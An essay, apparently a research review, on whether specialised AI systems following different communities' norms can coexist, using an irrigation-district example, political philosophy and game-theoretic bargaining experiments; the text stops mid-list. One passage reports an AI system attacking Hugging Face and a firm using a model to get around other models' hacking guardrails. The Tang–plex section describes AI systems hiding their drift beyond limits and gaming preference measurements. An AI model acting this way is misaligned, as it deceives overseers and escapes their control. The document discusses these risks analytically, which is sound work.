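# Can many specialised AI systems built to different communities' norms coexist?

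## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI system that answers questions, moderates a forum or manages a budget has to follow some standard of acceptable conduct. Often the provider sets that standard, as the default conduct of a general-purpose model offered to many communities for many tasks. But a hospital, a church, a trade union or a city can also have its own system, built or adapted to follow the rules its members already live by. If many communities do this, their systems will trade with one another, use the same roads, rivers and networks, and serve people who belong to several communities at once.

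One question is whether systems with different norms can stay compatible, meaning that they can act in the same world, and deal with each other where they must, without either side's norms preventing it. Compatibility does not require agreement. For example, two systems can follow opposite rules on Sunday trading and still settle an invoice. Another question is when divergence turns into serious conflict, meaning that the parties give up cooperation that both value, or make each other worse off, because of their norms.

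The remaining question is whether a few general-purpose models serving everybody would do better or worse than many specialised ones. Communities would still disagree if they shared a single model. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) points out that any shared system gives its users some options and withholds others, and some groups will always have preferred a different choice. The comparison is therefore between conflict among different communities' systems and conflict between those communities and the one provider they all depend on.

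### Norms and specialised systems

A community norm is a rule about acceptable conduct that a group shares and enforces by approval, disapproval or exclusion. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition in *Reading the Room* and stress that enforcement often comes with little explanation. A person who breaks a norm may meet only silence, avoidance or a deleted post. Many norms are also arbitrary. Dress codes and greeting rituals do nothing for anyone's material welfare, yet groups enforce them firmly. Some norms are rules that people cannot state, even though they recognise a breach. Leibo and colleagues call these implicit norms and give the example of how close to stand to the person one is talking to.

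A convention is closely related to a norm. It is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and people follow it because others do, as when they all drive on the same side of the road. A convention becomes a norm as well once people start to disapprove of those who depart from it.

A specialised system is an AI system built or adapted for one setting or community, whether or not its underlying model could do more. "Specialised" can mean narrow in capability or narrow in conduct, and discussions of this subject easily slip from one meaning to the other. A chess program is narrow in capability because it can only play chess. Boer and Sileno (2026), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, list chess, face recognition and job-shop scheduling as typical specialised behaviours in this older sense. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing,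 ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, illustrate narrow conduct by comparing a comedy-writing assistant with a corporate technical-support assistant. One model could run both, but a mildly offensive joke may be fine from the first and is unacceptable from the second. They say their case for specialisation does not rest on limits to what a model can do. They argue that even a model that could meet every cognitive demand would work less well if it had to behave the same way everywhere.

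The narrowness that matters for coexistence is in systems' conduct rather than their capabilities. Two systems with narrow capabilities may never interact, while two highly capable negotiators with different ideas of an acceptable deal may interact a great deal.

The same distinction helps explain how a general-purpose model's default conduct can fail some users. Boer and Sileno cite an OpenAI system's attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company says it had to install GLM, a Chinese model, to get around other models' guardrails against hacking while it was defending itself. Those other models had the capability, but their providers' rules of conduct, which made sense for the general public, did not suit a security team in the middle of an attack.

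### How to build a system to a community's norms

The easiest method is to write the norms down. An operator can put them in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before every conversation, or in a longer document of principles, often called a constitution. Developers can also use such a document in training. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the developers then train it on the results. Written norms are easy to inspect and change, but they omit implicit norms, which a community follows without stating them.

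Fine-tuning partly fills that gap. Developers train an existing model further on a smaller body of examples, such as a forum's past moderation decisions or its members' judgements about which of two answers is better. The model can learn patterns from these examples that no member has put into words. Wynn and colleagues object to the standard techniques, including Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of a model's answers). They argue that these techniques fit a model to individuals, or to an average over individuals, while a norm is a fact about what a group enforces. This objection seems right about ratings but applies less to a moderation log, which records enforcement.

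Few communities could train a large model from scratch, so both methods normally start from a shared base model, a single model that developers adapt into several specialised systems. Leibo and colleagues describe such an arrangement in their 2025 essay, in which the provider of the base model maintains basic safety guardrails and downstream developers adapt what the model treats as appropriate. Sharing a base model complicates the comparison between one model and many, because two communities' systems can behave very differently and still have the same gaps in knowledge.

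Human newcomers learn norms by watching, trying things and getting snubbed, rather than by any of these methods. Wynn and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can learn that way. They placed a newcomer agent in a group debate over expert-level exam questions, where two resident agents followed a hidden rule, such as replacing the word "because" with the invented word "brimble". When the newcomer broke the rule, the residents refused to share their reasoning. Access to that reasoning raised the newcomer's accuracy, so it had a good reason to learn the rule. An agent with only a memory of the last ten debates still failed to learn it, and its accuracy stalled below 0.3. Running the agent on a frontier model, Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem. Adding a separate component for working out the norm helped, more with some types of norm than others, but agents with that component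 copied the residents' meaningless quirks along with the real rule.

The experiment used deliberately odd rules that no model could know from training, so the result may not carry over to communities whose customs are extensively documented. But it seems that someone still has to supply the system with unwritten and fast-changing norms.

Norms can also get into a system without anyone choosing them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that agents developed by different organisations, or trained on different text, can carry different cultural and institutional assumptions. A company may think its purchasing agent is neutral until that agent deals with one developed elsewhere.

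### What counts as a norm conflict

As a running example, suppose two irrigation districts share a river, and each has its own water-scheduling system. The first district built its system to maximise the total harvest of both districts. The second built its system to protect whichever district is worse off. Both rules take account of the people in both districts. Each rule is a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for a group. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, a 2021 paper on bargaining between AI agents, treats welfare functions as one kind of norm. In a dry summer the two systems must settle on one schedule, and they will often rank the possible schedules differently.

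Huang and colleagues give a formal definition that fits this case. Each agent *i* has a set *P*ᵢ of actions that its norms permit, and a ranking of actions that its norms induce. Agents *i* and *j* are in conflict if either of two conditions holds:

- some action *a* belongs to *P*ᵢ but not to *P*ⱼ, so that one agent's norms permit what the other's forbid;
- for some pair of actions *a* and *b*, agent *i* ranks *a* below *b* while agent *j* ranks *b* below *a*.

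The first condition holds if the second district's system rules out any schedule that leaves a district below a minimum flow and the first district's system does not. The second condition holds if both systems would allow schedules *a* and *b* but prefer them in opposite order. Huang and colleagues call it a misaligned-norm state when such a conflict persists through every round of a stretch of interaction.

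Opposite rankings can cause trouble even where the norms are otherwise identical. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (2019) describes two cultures that recognise the same claims to right of way and differ only in whether an ambulance outranks a fire truck. If an ambulance from the culture that ranks ambulances higher meets a fire truck from the other culture, each has priority under its own norms, so both drive on. If the cultures are swapped, both wait.

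Taken alone, the definition is very broad. A Catholic seminary's study assistant might explain the use of wine in the Mass, while a Sunni Muslim school's assistant teaches that wine is forbidden. The two technically meet the first condition permanently, but this causes no problems because neither ever needs anything from the other. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), a paper on the logic of permissions and duties, limits conflict to norms that apply to the same behaviour in the same context. The overlap can be complete, as when one norm permits night pumping and another forbids it. One norm's scope can also fall within another's, as when a ban on all withdrawals in a drought meets a permission to withdraw drinking water. Or the norms can overlap only in part, as with a ban on night pumping and a permission to pump for livestock, which conflict only when somebody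 pumps for livestock at night.

A real overlap need not stop the parties from acting. If the first district's system permits a schedule that the second forbids, the two can still adopt a third schedule that both permit. The hard cases are those where no such schedule exists, or where several exist and each side insists on a different one. Boer and Sileno add a form of conflict that comparing single actions can miss, in which two norms each require something reasonable but the requirements cannot both be met. For example, one district's rules might require a full reservoir on Monday while the other's require a large release on Sunday. The formal definition covers this conflict only if the actions being compared are whole joint plans rather than separate steps.

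### Four degrees of conflict

The formal definition of a norm conflict does not distinguish harmless conflicts from ruinous ones. Huang and colleagues use a ten-point scale to score a negotiation over a cultural festival. The lowest scores go to mutually exclusive demands that leave no workable plan, higher scores to a fragile plan with grievances, and the top scores to a plan that everyone accepts. The scale does not cover agents that never meet or agents that damage each other. Adding those cases gives four degrees.

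The two study assistants are in a situation of *difference without contact*. Their norms, as written, are incompatible, but the assistants have no shared task that could fail.

*Friction* means that the parties find an arrangement, but it causes delay, workarounds or resentment. The districts might run a compromise schedule that engineers have to approve by hand every week because each system keeps flagging it as second best. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a rigid content moderation rule against slurs that catches members of a minority who have reclaimed a slur as an expression of identity. There is also friction if the group stays on the platform and appeals against each removal.

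*Failure to agree* means that both sides' norms keep them from reaching an arrangement that would leave both better off. For example, the two districts' scheduling systems reject each other's proposals, planting time passes without a joint schedule, and water that either district could have used flows to the sea.

*Mutual harm* goes further, because each party harms the other. One district opens its gates early to take water before the other can, the other does the same the next week, and both lose crops they would have saved by leaving the gates alone.

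Systems in the first two degrees still count as compatible. Serious conflict begins with failure to agree.

The two districts have the same norms in all three river cases, so how much their norms differ cannot by itself determine how bad the conflict gets. Scarcity and procedure may also matter. In their 2025 essay, Leibo and colleagues claim that disagreement turns disruptive mainly when a society's means of resolving conflict falter. Boer and Sileno claim only that, within one community, meta-rules (rules about which rule applies and which takes priority) usually settle conflicts between norms, provided that members can agree on the meta-rules and accept the results. Two districts that built their systems separately have no shared meta-rule unless somebody, perhaps a river authority or a court, provides one.

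### Kinds of evidence

There is little direct evidence on this question. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes research on the large-scale risks of interacting AI systems as just beginning, and it relies on existing literature and two constructed scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. Most of the relevant work comes from neighbouring subjects.

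Philosophical argument can establish whether peaceful difference is a coherent aim and what it would demand, but not how often it will come about. Game theory derives outcomes from the parties' assumed options and payoffs, but the real payoffs may differ. Models of mixing groups show when two conventions survive contact and when one displaces the other, but their simulated individuals are far simpler than people or language models, and a convention carries less moral weight than a religious duty. Human communities offer by far the longest record, but it is hard to apply to AI systems because people, unlike software, tire, intermarry and fear for their livelihoods.

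Experiments with language-model agents at least test the kind of system the question is about, but they are small. Huang and colleagues ran their festival negotiation three times under each condition. Observing deployed systems is more realistic but gives researchers less control over causes, and few of these systems follow norms that a community chose for itself. Comparisons of one model with many mostly measure how well a model serves different groups, or how often different models make the same mistake. Researchers could get good results on both measures and still learn little about how two communities' systems would divide a river's water.

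## The philosophical case for many systems and the case against it

Leibo and colleagues make the most developed argument for building many systems. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They present the argument at length in their 2024 paper on appropriateness and more briefly in the 2025 essay, which compares society to a patchwork quilt. They argue from moral disagreement to the design of AI systems.

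### Disagreement that does not go away

According to Leibo and colleagues, much work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want) treats moral disagreement as a kind of mistake. On this view, rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would end up with the same values. Leibo and colleagues call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. Such an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were.

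Leibo and colleagues think the evidence is against the axiom, because many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Christians believe that each person has a soul, for example, and Buddhists deny it. Some communities think a fair division gives everybody an equal turn, while others divide by need, effort or rank. Leibo and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the axiom, however. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which a geometer can keep or replace and get a consistent geometry either way, although flat geometry does not describe the surface of a sphere.

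They also explain why conversation so often fails to settle such things. People cannot easily tell which of their own rules are useful. For example, a group of foragers might avoid a poisonous plant because they believe it is sacred, and punish anyone who eats it exactly as they would punish someone who broke a rule with no practical use. Both rules feel the same to the group, so it is hard for its members to work out by reasoning which rules are worth keeping.

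Disagreement under real conditions, even good ones, cannot show what would happen under ideal ones. A reader of the essay's online version raised a related objection, that Yudkowsky's AI would act only where people's values already agree and so would impose nothing on anyone. Leibo and colleagues replied that somebody has to work out where values agree, and will do so with the concepts of their own culture, so the result would look just like an imposed answer to people from another culture. They conceded that their reply counts against every practical version of the idea but not against the idea in the abstract.

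That concession does little to weaken the case for many systems, which does not depend on the axiom being false. Even if everybody would agree after three hundred years of discussion, the systems that communities build this decade will have to interact while their owners still disagree.

They go further than they need to by also refusing to assume that communities will converge on facts. They regard standards of evidence as norms that vary between communities. But they separate disagreements that better information could resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and coexistence depends a good deal on resolving the first kind. The two irrigation districts can disagree forever about whether to favour the total harvest or the worse-off district, but they have to agree on how much water is in the reservoir. Any court that heard their dispute would have to establish that too.

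### What holds a divided society together

The next step in the argument is that societies hold together through conventions, norms and institutions such as courts and legislatures, rather than through shared values. Legislators from opposing parties can disagree about almost everything and still pass laws, as long as they follow the rules of the chamber. Leibo and colleagues give several reasons why people comply with rules they dislike. They may accept the process as legitimate, as a litigant does when obeying an unfavourable ruling. The state may force them, as the US federal government did when it enforced school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*. They may benefit from the system as a whole, or simply be used to it.

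This is why they claim that disagreement turns disruptive mainly when such institutions falter. The 2024 paper supports this with work by Tainter and by Fernández-Dols, who argue that even serious malice between parts of a society does not bring it down unless its institutions fail more broadly.

The trouble with this step is that deep moral disagreement can itself break institutions. The United States had Congress, the Supreme Court and regular elections to contain the dispute over slavery, but these failed in large part because the two sides cared too much about the outcome to accept losing.

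People who accept an unfavourable ruling also share a view of what counts as a proper procedure. Leibo and colleagues grant this, saying that diverse societies often rely on widely held procedural norms and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. So their position, which is plausible, is that a society can manage with some moral agreement, but much less than alignment researchers tend to assume.

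Leibo and colleagues also recognise that communities assert their norms against outsiders, and they think a healthy society has to manage such claims instead of simply rejecting them. For example, a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, environmental groups lobby for laws that bind everyone, and indigenous communities try to make outside developers negotiate under traditional land rules. Communities with their own AI systems would presumably assert their norms through those systems too.

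### The design principles and the blandness argument

Leibo and colleagues draw four design principles from all this:

- *Contextual grounding*: a system needs information about where, when and for whom it is acting, including the region, people's social roles and local holidays.
- *Community customisation*: communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
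- *Continual adaptation*: a system should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval, because norms change.
- *Polycentric governance*: users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each have some authority over a system's conduct, with defined roles. The term comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources.

They also argue against using one system everywhere. If a model's designers do not know whether a user is alone in a quiet library or with friends in a busy casino, they have to choose behaviour that would be acceptable in the less forgiving place. A model designed this way for every possible setting ends up talking like a corporate helpline. It rarely offends anyone, but it is not much use to a person who wants comfort, a good joke or an expert opinion. This is why they think greater ability alone would not make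 one system suit every setting.

In the 2024 paper, the comedy and technical-support assistants are two apps on one phone, and both use the same language model. Someone who opens the comedy app has accepted the norms of comedy and cannot reasonably complain when the app makes a joke.

This example reveals a weakness in the argument. One model behaves well in both apps because the choice of app supplies the missing context. Leibo and colleagues themselves blame much of the blandness on missing context, and they say the remedy is more to put that context into the prompt than to retrain the model. So a general-purpose model that knew it was helping with a comedy routine could drop the helpline manner, with no need for a separate system. Their claim that a single system must be bland is true of a system that behaves the same way everywhere, but a general-purpose model need not do that. How well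 current models adjust to different groups needs to be measured.

More context would still leave two problems. One is privacy, because some of the most useful context is sensitive, such as a user's age, race or location. Leibo and colleagues cite a study which found that automated filters often give high toxicity scores to posts by drag queens, because the filters don't detect that the insults are playful. A filter would need information about the speaker to get this right, and a general-purpose provider would have to collect that information about everybody. People who choose a community's own system reveal much of the relevant context by choosing it.

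The other problem is authority. A provider might not let its general-purpose model teach a strict religious school's view of marriage, even when the model has been told it is serving that school, because the provider does not want its product to say such things. Leibo and colleagues expect providers to set stricter rules for their models than social networks set for users, since a model's output seems to come from the company itself. Giving the model more context would not make the provider more willing. This seems a better argument for many systems than the one about blandness, because it concerns who gets to decide what a model may teach.

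However, having many systems does not guarantee peace. Leibo and colleagues point out that users of some apps may be outraged that apps with other norms exist at all.

### Who sets the guardrails

The proposal allows a good deal of centralisation, because the provider of a shared base model would still maintain its guardrails. In the 2024 paper, these guardrails cover fundamental ethical and legal matters as well as safety, so someone has to decide which matters are fundamental.

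An obvious answer is to include only principles that everyone shares. The political philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished thick morality, the detailed moral code of a particular community, from thin morality, the few general principles that many codes have in common. His example in *Thick and Thin* (1994) was people marching through Prague in 1989 with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". Viewers abroad understood and supported them at once, although Czechs would have had their own detailed ideas of what a just society required. Walzer thought that people live by a thick morality from the start, rather than building one up from thin principles, and notice the thin part only on special occasions.

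Leibo and colleagues use this distinction to argue for a stronger conclusion, that any attempt to write supposedly neutral principles into an AI system will import assumptions from some particular thick morality, usually the designers'. They apply this even to preventing human extinction, which sounds like a goal anybody could share. People start to disagree when they have to decide how much money should go to that goal rather than to caring for the sick or protecting what is sacred.

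If Leibo and colleagues are right, their own guardrails have the same defect. Their hardest example is an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. May the provider of the base model stop it, or would that be an abuse of power? They say this kind of question has no single answer. They suggest involving the affected groups in writing the policy, and expect many people to be working on the problem for a long time.

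A guardrail can come from one culture and still be acceptable to many others. For example, engineers in California might write a rule against helping anyone make nerve gas, and a Buddhist monastery and a trade union could both endorse it for their own reasons. Contested guardrails, such as rules about blasphemy or sexual content, are more difficult. If every community builds on the same base model, the model's provider settles these matters for all of them, which is much of what people dislike about relying on one general-purpose model. Communities would have more freedom if they could switch between several base models or run one on their own computers, but so would extremist networks.

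### The charge of relativism

Leibo and colleagues argue that some ways of learning norms, adapting them and resolving conflicts over them work better than others, and that researchers can study these processes rigorously even though the content of norms varies. They say it misunderstands their view to conclude that, without a neutral standard, anything a community does is as good as anything else. They describe their view as pragmatism about a world in which people hold many different values.

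The reply does answer the charge that Leibo and colleagues have no standards, since they judge social arrangements by whether these keep disagreement from turning into destructive conflict. But that standard is too permissive, because a caste system might be very stable. Leibo and colleagues are aware that accepted conduct can be terrible. The 2024 paper mentions slavery as something people once considered appropriate and now find abhorrent. On their view, though, people today can condemn it only from within their own morality, not from any neutral position.

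Perhaps that is enough, since a person can be wholly committed to opposing slavery without first proving that every rational being must agree. But it does mean that preventing conflict cannot be the only aim. Another reader of the online version said that some practices are simply atrocities, and that they would push back against a community that considered such practices essential to its culture, not compromise with it. Many people would agree, including many who like the picture of the quilt. For them, the urgent question is what protects people inside the bad communities in the patchwork.

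### The right to leave

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people differ so much that no single community could be the best one for all of them. He therefore proposed a framework in which people can found communities, try to attract members, and leave for somewhere they like better. A community may be as strict as it likes because its members have joined voluntarily and are free to go. It can abolish private property among them, although Nozick thought a state would wrong its citizens by doing so.

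Nozick knew that real communities would not fit this picture exactly. They interfere with each other and need a way to settle disputes. Moving is expensive, and people may not know what the alternatives are. Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant or stop them from leaving. So his framework includes a central authority that protects the right to leave and settles conflicts the communities cannot settle peacefully themselves.

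When two districts share a river, a farmer who dislikes her district's rule for sharing the water can sell her land and move to the other district, but neither district can move away from the river. The right to leave therefore helps people who disagree with their own community much more than it helps two communities that disagree with each other.

Chandran Kukathas argues for a still weaker central authority. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a good society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. People may associate as they wish and may leave, and no authority should impose a common idea of justice on the islands. He would tolerate even communities that treat some of their members badly, because an authority with the power to correct every unjust community could itself be unjust, and its errors would affect everybody. He also holds that members remain free to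 leave even when they would lose a great deal by leaving.

Critics have doubted this last claim. Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people with the most reason to leave a group are often the least able to. For example, a girl whose community gives her little schooling and marries her off early can hardly use her right to leave.

Specialised AI systems could make her position worse. If her tutor, her search tool and her medical adviser all follow the community's norms, she may never find out what life is like elsewhere. An advantage of general-purpose models is that they could tell her, as long as she can reach one. A defender of many systems could answer that the common guardrails should include access to outside information, but a community that wants to keep its members from leaving would object to that requirement.

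Leibo and colleagues rely on a similar mechanism in the 2024 paper. They cite the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 model, in which people move to the town whose mix of services suits them, and this improves provision overall. Likewise, people might choose communities whose AI systems follow norms they like. Leibo and colleagues note that the model assumes people can move easily, which may not be true if a community is also a person's main social network. Many people have stayed on large social media platforms despite disagreeing with other users there, because they would lose their audience or income if they left.

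They also take from Walzer what they call the hard problem of toleration. A society can easily tolerate one odd person and that person's odd assistant, but a large group finds it much harder to tolerate a smaller group it considers unacceptable. Giving everyone a personalised AI system does not address the harder case.

### Rawls on truces

John Rawls agreed that people in a free society will go on disagreeing about religion and morality even when they reason well. But in *Political Liberalism* (1993) he argued that a mere truce between them, which he called a *modus vivendi*, is a poor basis for living together. His example was Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither could win, and either side would have stopped once it became strong enough.

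Rawls wanted what he called an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the same basic political principles for its own moral reasons and so keeps supporting them even if it becomes more powerful. A Catholic might defend religious freedom because faith has no value unless it is freely chosen, and an atheist because the state should not interfere with belief.

This distinction is a problem for the claim that institutions can hold a society together whatever people value. Of the reasons for compliance that Leibo and colleagues list, coercion and self-interest depend on who is currently strong. Habit may outlast a shift in power for a while, but only a belief that the process is legitimate gives a newly powerful group a reason to keep to the rules.

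AI could make such shifts sudden. Suppose the first irrigation district gets a scheduling system that forecasts rain two weeks further ahead, which lets the district fill its reservoir before the other reacts. If the first district accepted the joint schedule only because it could not do better alone, it now has a reason to abandon that schedule.

Rawls supplied the best reply to his own objection. He thought a truce could turn into a consensus as people who had accepted the rules reluctantly found life better under them, began to trust each other, and eventually valued the rules for their own sake. Leibo and colleagues mention another way conflict might soften. Walzer hypothesised that societies are more cooperative when their members belong to many different groups. For example, a farmer with cousins in the other district and friends in its church may think twice about taking its water.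 These processes are slow, though. The religious truces in Europe took generations to become anything more, and they sometimes broke down on the way.

### Whether bounded systems would stay bounded

One reader of the 2025 essay expected AI systems to outthink humanity within about ten years, and objected that making chatbots polite in context missed the point. Leibo and colleagues answered that inappropriate behaviour will cause far more harm as people give AI systems more authority. They think the basic danger is one system or coalition gaining overwhelming power, so they would strengthen institutions that spread power rather than try to remove the desire for it from every agent.

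Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes giving each community an AI steward that cares only about that community. Tang calls this steward a *kami*, after the Shinto spirits of particular places. The steward of a river would have no ambition to run the forest next to it. In a published conversation, Tang and plex, a pseudonymous AI safety researcher, discuss whether a world of such stewards could last.

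Plex thinks it would not. A more capable agent can plan further ahead and steer towards situations that give it more control, so a small lead tends to grow. If several powerful systems each look after a human population while competing with one another, those that use fewer resources on their humans have more left for competing, and they win over many rounds. A rule that every system must support 100,000 people would not help much, because each would look for the way to comply that used the fewest resources.

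According to plex, people would also push towards AI systems with fewer limits. It is easier to tell an AI to build a billion-dollar company than to supervise it closely, and plex expects systems with fewer limits to earn more. It is also much easier to hide how far a system has moved beyond its limits than to detect it. A takeover could therefore happen without anyone planning it, as firms and individuals handed over one decision after another for convenience.

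Tang's best reply is that societies have restrained profitable technologies before. Manufacturers stopped making Freon, which damages the ozone layer, after governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Plex answered that good substitutes existed and that Freon mattered far less to the economy than AI does. Tang replied that the substitutes were not ready when governments agreed to the phase-out, and the deadline forced companies to develop them. That correction seems fair, and it weakens the claim that restraint has to wait for good substitutes. But it does not address the difference in economic importance, or the worry that a hidden AI system is hard to find.

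They also disagree about whether serving each community well produces a good result overall. Tang thinks moral questions become much easier when a steward has to consider only one community, and that communities can resolve their remaining differences by moving up one level at a time. Plex worries that every steward could do well by its own community while the whole system drifts towards something nobody would have chosen. Tang suggests that public measurements of people's preferences might reveal such a drift. Plex agrees that they would help for a while, but expects a sufficiently capable system to learn how to make the measurements look good while people's lives get worse.

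Tang wants communities to learn to control present-day systems, such as the algorithms that recommend posts on social media, and use them to improve human cooperation before they start using powerful stewards. Tang finds some encouragement in the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that wheat and farmers domesticated each other, which suggests that a slower community can shape a faster one. The analogy is limited, however, because wheat could not replace its farmers with something cheaper.

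Tang and plex start from different positions, but both want a stable overarching arrangement that prevents very bad outcomes and leaves people free to live differently within it. Nozick's central authority and the guardrails on a shared base model serve much the same purpose. Tang and plex disagree about whether anyone can set up and maintain such an arrangement before competition makes its limits meaningless.

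The answer probably depends on what the systems can do. Plex's argument is strongest for systems that can improve themselves and acquire resources freely, and much weaker for a water-scheduling program whose operators can inspect it and switch it off. The argument also doesn't favour a few general-purpose models, since a handful of companies competing to sell them would face the same temptation to remove limits. Plex's remedy is a theory of alignment that still works for systems far more capable than people. Nobody has such a theory, and plex regards Tang's work on cooperation as one of the more useful ways to improve the chances of finding one.

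## How different ideas of fairness make bargaining fail

Even if a durable arrangement ruled out the worst outcomes, the two irrigation districts would still have to divide the river. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how they might fail to agree even though both want a deal and both have a defensible idea of fairness. Julian Stastny and colleagues analysed how this can happen between AI systems in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They imagine organisations that train their systems separately and release them to deal with each other without first agreeing on the norms the systems should follow.

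### When reasonable norms can collide

Stastny and colleagues start with coordination problems, in which several good outcomes exist and the parties have to settle on the same one. A good outcome here is Pareto-optimal, meaning nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. It is also an equilibrium, meaning neither party gains by changing its behaviour alone.

In a *pure coordination* problem, the parties do not mind which good outcome they get. Suppose the districts must close a shared canal for cleaning on the same day, and Monday and Tuesday suit both equally well. They might still fail to coordinate if a message goes missing, but they have no reason to disagree about the day.

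In a *bargaining problem*, the parties prefer different good outcomes. The problem is *symmetric* if the parties could swap payoffs. Say that cleaning on Monday is worth 3 to the first district and 2 to the second, while cleaning on Tuesday is worth 2 and 3. If the districts choose the day by tossing a coin that both can see, each gets 2.5 on average. Every impartial welfare function, one that ignores which party gets which payoff, supports the coin toss. The total is 5 on either day, and no other method gives the worse-off district a better average. A system built to maximise the total and one built to protect the worse-off district could both accept the coin toss.

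An *asymmetric* bargaining problem has no such obvious answer, although impartial norms still rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two good outcomes, one worth 15 to the first party and 10 to the second, and the other worth 1 and 11. If the second party insists on the latter, it gains 1 and the first party loses 14. The total is lower, the gap is wider and the worse-off party has less, so no impartial norm supports the demand. The hard cases are those in which reasonable principles support more than one outcome.

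### The river as a game

The simplest of these hard cases applies to the two districts. Each district's system submits one of two water schedules, B or S, without knowing which one the other will submit. If the schedules differ, the districts have no joint plan and both lose the harvest. The table gives the value of each result.

| Result | First district | Second district | Total | Worse-off district | Product |
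|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both submit B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both submit S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin decides between B and S (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Schedules differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first district's system maximises the total harvest, so it submits B, which yields 5 in total, against 4 under S. The second district's system protects whichever district is worse off, so it submits S, which gives each district at least 2, against 1 under B. Because the schedules differ, both districts get nothing. This is the worst possible result under either norm, even though neither system cheated or miscalculated.

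The two districts would fail to agree even if each held the norm that favours the other. B favours the first district and S favours the second. With the norms swapped, the first district's system would submit S and the second's would submit B, each at its own district's expense. The schedules would still differ, so the failure does not depend on each district picking the norm that suits it.

Tossing a fair coin that both systems can see would give the districts 3 and 1.5 on average. This maximises the product of their gains, as the Nash bargaining solution requires. If *p* is the chance of choosing B, the first district expects 2 + 2*p* and the second expects 2 − *p*. Their product is 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which is highest when *p* is one half. The fair coin also satisfies a rival rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that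 fraction is three quarters.

But tossing a coin is itself a third norm. A system that maximises the total harvest ranks it below B (4.5 against 5), and a system that protects the worse-off district ranks it below S (1.5 against 2). Both systems rank it far above getting nothing, but a system that can only submit its favourite schedule cannot accept it.

The calculation also depends on what each district would get without a deal, which the table sets at zero. Suppose the second district had wells that could give it a harvest worth 1.5 on its own. Schedule B would then leave it worse off than no deal, yet B would still have the highest total. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that people do not usually count maximising the total as a bargaining solution because it can leave a party with less than it would get without a deal.

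### Experiments with small learning agents

Stastny and colleagues tested whether trained agents fail in this way. Theirs was early work, with small neural networks in simple games.

Two of their four games had a single obvious way to cooperate. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Both therefore do best if each takes only coins of its own colour.

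The other two games, a repeated B and S game and a new coin game, were asymmetric bargaining problems. The coin game has two coins on the grid at a time. Both players must step on the "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and it rewards one of them more than the other. Only the player whose colour matches the "disagreement coin" can collect it. The players' total reward is highest when they always go for the cooperation coin. A norm that also takes inequality into account lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a disagreement coin.

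The researchers compared agents that had trained together (*self-play*) with agents that had trained separately (*cross-play*). Separately trained agents usually cooperated when the game had one obvious way to do so. In the bargaining games, they cooperated slightly less than agents that had trained together if they had the same welfare function, and much less if they had different ones.

Each pair's score runs from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for an ideal outcome under at least one of the norms. In the new coin game, two agents that maximised total welfare scored 0.82, and two that also counted inequality scored 0.95. A pair with one of each scored 0.12, but 0.92 when the two agents swapped roles.

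This large gap probably arises because conflict requires one party to make a claim that the other rejects. A disadvantaged player that counts inequality takes coins that a total-welfare partner does not think it should take. If the advantaged player counts inequality instead, it is willing to give up coins that its partner never tries to collect. The same two norms can therefore be compatible or incompatible depending on which player holds which norm.

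The researchers also used LOLA, a training method with no explicit welfare function in which each agent considers how its behaviour affects the other's learning. In the B and S game, some of these agents learned to settle on B and others on S, and agents that had learned different options failed to coordinate when paired. So developers could create this problem without choosing a norm.

The agents knew each other's rewards exactly, which real negotiators rarely do. The researchers also discarded runs of the B and S game in which an agent trained to maximise the total reward instead learned the egalitarian schedule. The experiments therefore show that separately trained systems can fail because of their norms, but not how often deployed systems would.

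### Agents that can switch norms

The remedy that Stastny and colleagues propose is a norm-adaptive agent, which can act on more than one norm and switch between them according to its counterpart. Their version modifies tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating with cooperators and punishing cheats. It works as follows:

1. The developers give the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions, and the agent starts with one of them.
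2. The agent acts on that welfare function and checks whether its counterpart's moves fit it.
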